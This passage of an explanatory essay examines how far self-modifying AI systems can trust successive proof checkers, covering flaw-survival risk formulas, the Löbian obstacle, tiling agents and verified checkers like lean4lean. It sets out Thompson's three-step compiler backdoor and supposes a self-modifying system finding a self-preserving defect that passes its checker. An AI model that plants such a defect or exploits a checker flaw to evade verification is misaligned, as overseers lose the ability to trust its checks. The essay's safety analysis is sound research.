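It helps to release repairs separately from new features. Lean 4.32.2 was a point release for one kernel repair, whereas version 4.33.0 had 208 changes, including 53 new features (Lean, 2026). Most of those 208 changes were outside the kernel, but some could still affect a system that relies on more than the kernel's check.

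Replacing the checker also makes the old one's record less useful. If a long run of confirmed approvals has reduced the probability of a flaw from 10% to almost zero, a complete rewrite by the same team brings it back to 10%. It may not be worth replacing a checker that has a good record just to get a faster one.

Repairs by outside engineers lower the risk here too. If the engineers are ten times as likely to repair each new flaw as the system is to trigger it, the risk over 100 versions is about 9% instead of 63%.

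The system can also keep its first checker as a permanent second check. If every modification has to pass both the first checker and the current one, the risk can't exceed the first checker's q, as long as no modification can interfere with the first checker. But the system can then never use a kind of proof that the first checker rejects.

### A flawed checker can approve a flawed successor

In a self-modifying system, the current checker has to approve the next one. Suppose that every new checker must be sound to be approved. If the first checker is sound, it approves only a sound second checker, which approves only a sound third, and so on. The risk over the whole chain is then at most the q of the first checker, as if the system had never replaced it.

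If the first checker has a flaw, it may approve a successor with the same flaw or a worse one. Similarly, a flaw in Rocq's termination check let a MetaRocq proof pass.

How easily flaws survive strongly affects later versions. If each update has a 1% chance of adding a flaw (a = 0.01) and an existing flaw survives each update with probability h, the probability that the current version is flawed eventually settles at a/[1 − h(1 − a)].

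| Chance that a flaw survives an update (h) | Chance that the current version is flawed, after many updates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% |

Some bugs in Rocq lasted more than a decade, so its history resembles the lower rows more than the upper ones. A rarely triggered flaw also has more time to do damage if it survives into later versions. With r = 10^-6 and 10,000 modifications per version, a flaw has a 1% chance of taking effect within one version, but about a 9% chance over its whole life if h is 90%.

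A defect can survive even when nobody can see it in the source code. Ken Thompson showed how in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler translates source code into machine code. The C compiler is written in C, so programmers need an existing compiler to build each new one.

Thompson began with the harmless example of adding a new symbol, \v, to a compiler to stand for character number 11. The first time, a programmer has to write the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the number with \v, because the running compiler already translates \v to 11. From then on, the number exists only in the machine code, and each compiler copies it into the next. If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, every later compiler would contain the error, even though its source code looked correct.

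His attack used the same mechanism:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Build this compiler, then delete the changes from the source code.

The compiler's source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. Reading or even rewriting the login program doesn't help.

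An accidental bug is unlikely to copy itself this precisely, although the wrong-number example doesn't require bad intent. A system that searches for whatever passes its checker could also find a self-preserving defect that nobody designed. In 2025, Lean's developers replaced their old compiler with one that is written in Lean and now compiles itself, so a defect could in principle persist there in the same way.

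David A. Wheeler's dissertation on diverse double-compiling (2009) describes a way to detect hidden changes in a compiler. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build process is deterministic, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The unrelated compiler serves as a second checker, and the method fails only if both compilers contain the same hidden change.

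### The Löbian obstacle

The argument that a sound checker approves only sound successors requires the checker to verify a proof that the successor is sound. Such a proof may not exist if the successor is as strong as the checker.

Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. Write □φ for "T has a proof of φ". T can express this statement because arithmetic can encode proofs as numbers. To certify its own reliability, T would have to prove

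□φ → φ

for every statement φ, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, says that T can prove this only for statements φ that it already proves. The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. In words, L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ".
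3. If T had a proof of L, it would also prove □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. It would prove □L as well, by checking the proof of L line by line. It would therefore prove φ.
4. T can carry out the reasoning in step 3 itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
5. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → φ.
6. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By checking this proof, T also proves □L.
7. From steps 5 and 6, T proves φ.

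If T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it could therefore prove every φ, including False. A consistent T can't do this.

Suppose a system using T considers a successor that also uses T and acts only when it has proved an action safe. The current system can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves it safe. It must still infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe", and Löb's theorem allows that inference only for actions the current system has already proved safe. It can't examine every future action in advance, especially if the successor is meant to find better actions than the current system could. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in the paper that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces.

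The Löbian obstacle is a limit of logic and would remain even if the checker's code were perfect. It can make a sound checker reject a successor that may be good, whereas a soundness bug makes a checker accept too much and is something engineers can repair. Adding □φ → φ as an axiom of the same system, so that □ also covers proofs that use the new axiom, would not remove the obstacle safely, because the system could then prove False.

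The missing proof also doesn't suggest that T is unreliable. Such a proof would be poor evidence of reliability anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own soundness. *Metamath Zero* (2019), a paper about a small proof checker, similarly calls a prover's proof of its own correctness "a type of circular proof".

### Ways around the obstacle

A stronger system can certify a weaker one. Suppose T_1 is T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, T_2 is T_1 plus the same axiom about T_1, and so on. A system that starts with T_100 can certify a successor that uses T_99, which can certify one that uses T_98. This would be enough for the chain of 100 checker versions, but each new checker would be able to prove less than the one before. Starting from an infinitely high level doesn't make the chain endless, because the levels are indexed by ordinal numbers,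 and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this descent. One method adds a number k whose value the system can't determine. If the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the current system can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. People outside the system can take k to be as large as they like, so the chain doesn't have to stop at any fixed length. But it is unclear what k would mean to a real system, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that their methods leave the underlying puzzles "only partially addressed".

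A simpler way is for the current checker to prove a weaker claim, that its successor accepts only statements that also have a proof under the original rules. It doesn't have to prove that everything the successor accepts is true. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out proving the weaker claim, because it is an ordinary claim about a program. People who trust the original rules can then trust the whole chain.

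Jared Davis built a chain of this kind for his dissertation *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). His system, Milawa, starts with a very simple proof checker, Level 1, and ends with a much more capable one, Level 11. For each later level, Davis supplied a proof that it accepts only formulas that Level 1 could also prove. The later checkers allow shorter proofs of these formulas.

For a self-modifying system, this would bring back the ceiling, with q covering the original rules and the first checker. The designers would have to build in the special rule for replacing checkers, since the system couldn't derive it from a general requirement that every change be safe. The system also couldn't adopt stronger axioms later, even with good reasons to believe them.

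### Trust based on probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this idea and examines when an agent that maximizes expected utility would have no reason to change its own later choices. In the paper's terms, the agent's properties then "tile", because they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

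The agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it received its current information. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If its success depends only on its behavior, every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because this agent chooses everything in advance, it never has to trust a later choice that it can't predict.

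The main theorem therefore concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time. In outline, it compares forcing a later action through self-modification with leaving that choice open:

1. The modification is worth the same as leaving the code alone and later taking the forced action anyway.
2. The best later action available is at least as good as the forced one.
3. The agent expects its own later choice to be at least as good as the best one available.

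So the agent never strictly prefers the modification. The third step is an assumption that plays the same role as □φ → φ in the logical version. Demski and colleagues admit that it is strong, since it resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes it slightly by letting the agent underestimate how good its later choice will be by some amount. A self-modification can look better by at most that amount.

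The theorem also assumes that each modification changes the response to only one observation and can't force another modification, which excludes the long chains that matter here. The paper describes its results as mathematical sketches. Even a complete proof would show only that the agent has no motive to change its decision rule. A bug in the code that estimates the utilities could still affect every later choice.

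### Verified checkers in 2026

Researchers have been proving the correctness of real proof checkers for about two decades. According to *Metamath Zero*, the earliest known case of a prover verifying its own implementation is John Harrison's work on HOL Light in 2006. Harrison proved that a model of the kernel was sound. But the kernel was written in OCaml, which then allowed programs to alter text after creating it. A user could therefore prove one theorem and then edit it to state another. Harrison's proof about the model did not rule this out.

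Löb's and Gödel's theorems limit this work too. HOL Light uses higher-order logic (HOL), and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that researchers don't expect to prove HOL sound within HOL unless they add an axiom that makes the system stronger.

| Checker | Main result | Main gap or assumption | Prover that checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle, a version of HOL Light | The machine code outputs only valid theorems of higher-order logic | An added assumption about set theory | HOL4 |
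| MetaRocq | A type checker follows Rocq's rules | The termination check | Rocq |
| lean4lean | The main functions follow Lean's typing rules | Data types and the addition of new definitions | Lean |

Candle has the most extensive proof, which covers the checker, the compiler and the resulting machine code (Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell, 2022). A compiler defect of Thompson's kind would contradict the theorem. But Candle uses HOL Light's logic, which is much simpler than Rocq's or Lean's and makes such a proof easier.

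MetaRocq verifies a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic. According to Carneiro, it can't yet check Rocq's standard library, because it lacks template polymorphism and one of the rules for comparing functions. It also takes the termination check as given, although that check has repeatedly let inconsistencies into Rocq.

The checker lean4lean can check all of Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and in one test took 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel. The proof that it works correctly is incomplete. Carneiro has verified the four central functions for a fixed collection of definitions, but not the function that adds a new definition, without which nobody can use the kernel. The proof also relies on some properties of Lean's typing rules that Carneiro now lists as conjectures, because he found an error in his earlier proof of them. POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory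 of Lean* (2026), the summary of a January conference talk, says that nobody had yet formalized the proof that Lean's logic is sound.

The code for data types, where lean4lean inherited the Collatz flaw from the official kernel, is also unverified. In both Rocq and Lean, then, some of the most serious recent bugs were in parts that the proofs don't cover. This is probably because complicated features are hard both to implement and to verify.

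Even an unfinished proof can expose bugs, though. While verifying lean4lean, Carneiro could not prove that a certain shortcut was safe. Lean stores a small number with each expression to record whether it contains certain variables. For an expression nested about 17 million levels deep, the calculation of this number overflowed. The program reported an error but continued with the value zero, which meant "no variables", and this could make two different universe levels look equal. Random testing would almost never have produced such an expression.

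Lean's developers changed the program so that it crashes instead of continuing. Carneiro's proof still depends on an assumption about this code that is false in strict logical terms, although he argues that no running program can reach a case where the assumption fails.

Successive versions of a verified checker still share the same axioms, the same definition of "correct", the prover that checked the correctness proof, and the hardware. Versions of lean4lean also share Lean's compiler and runtime, and the data structure for expressions, which the official kernel uses too.

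Let q_0 be the probability of a flaw in something that all versions share, and q the probability of a separate flaw in each version. If every flaw eventually takes effect, the risk is

1 − (1 − q_0)(1 − q)^(n/m).

With 100 versions and q_0 = 1%, verification that reduced q from 1% to 0.01% would lower the total risk from about 64% to about 2%. Reducing q further could at best bring the risk down to 1%, because verifying each new version doesn't reduce the chance of a mistake in the parts that never change.
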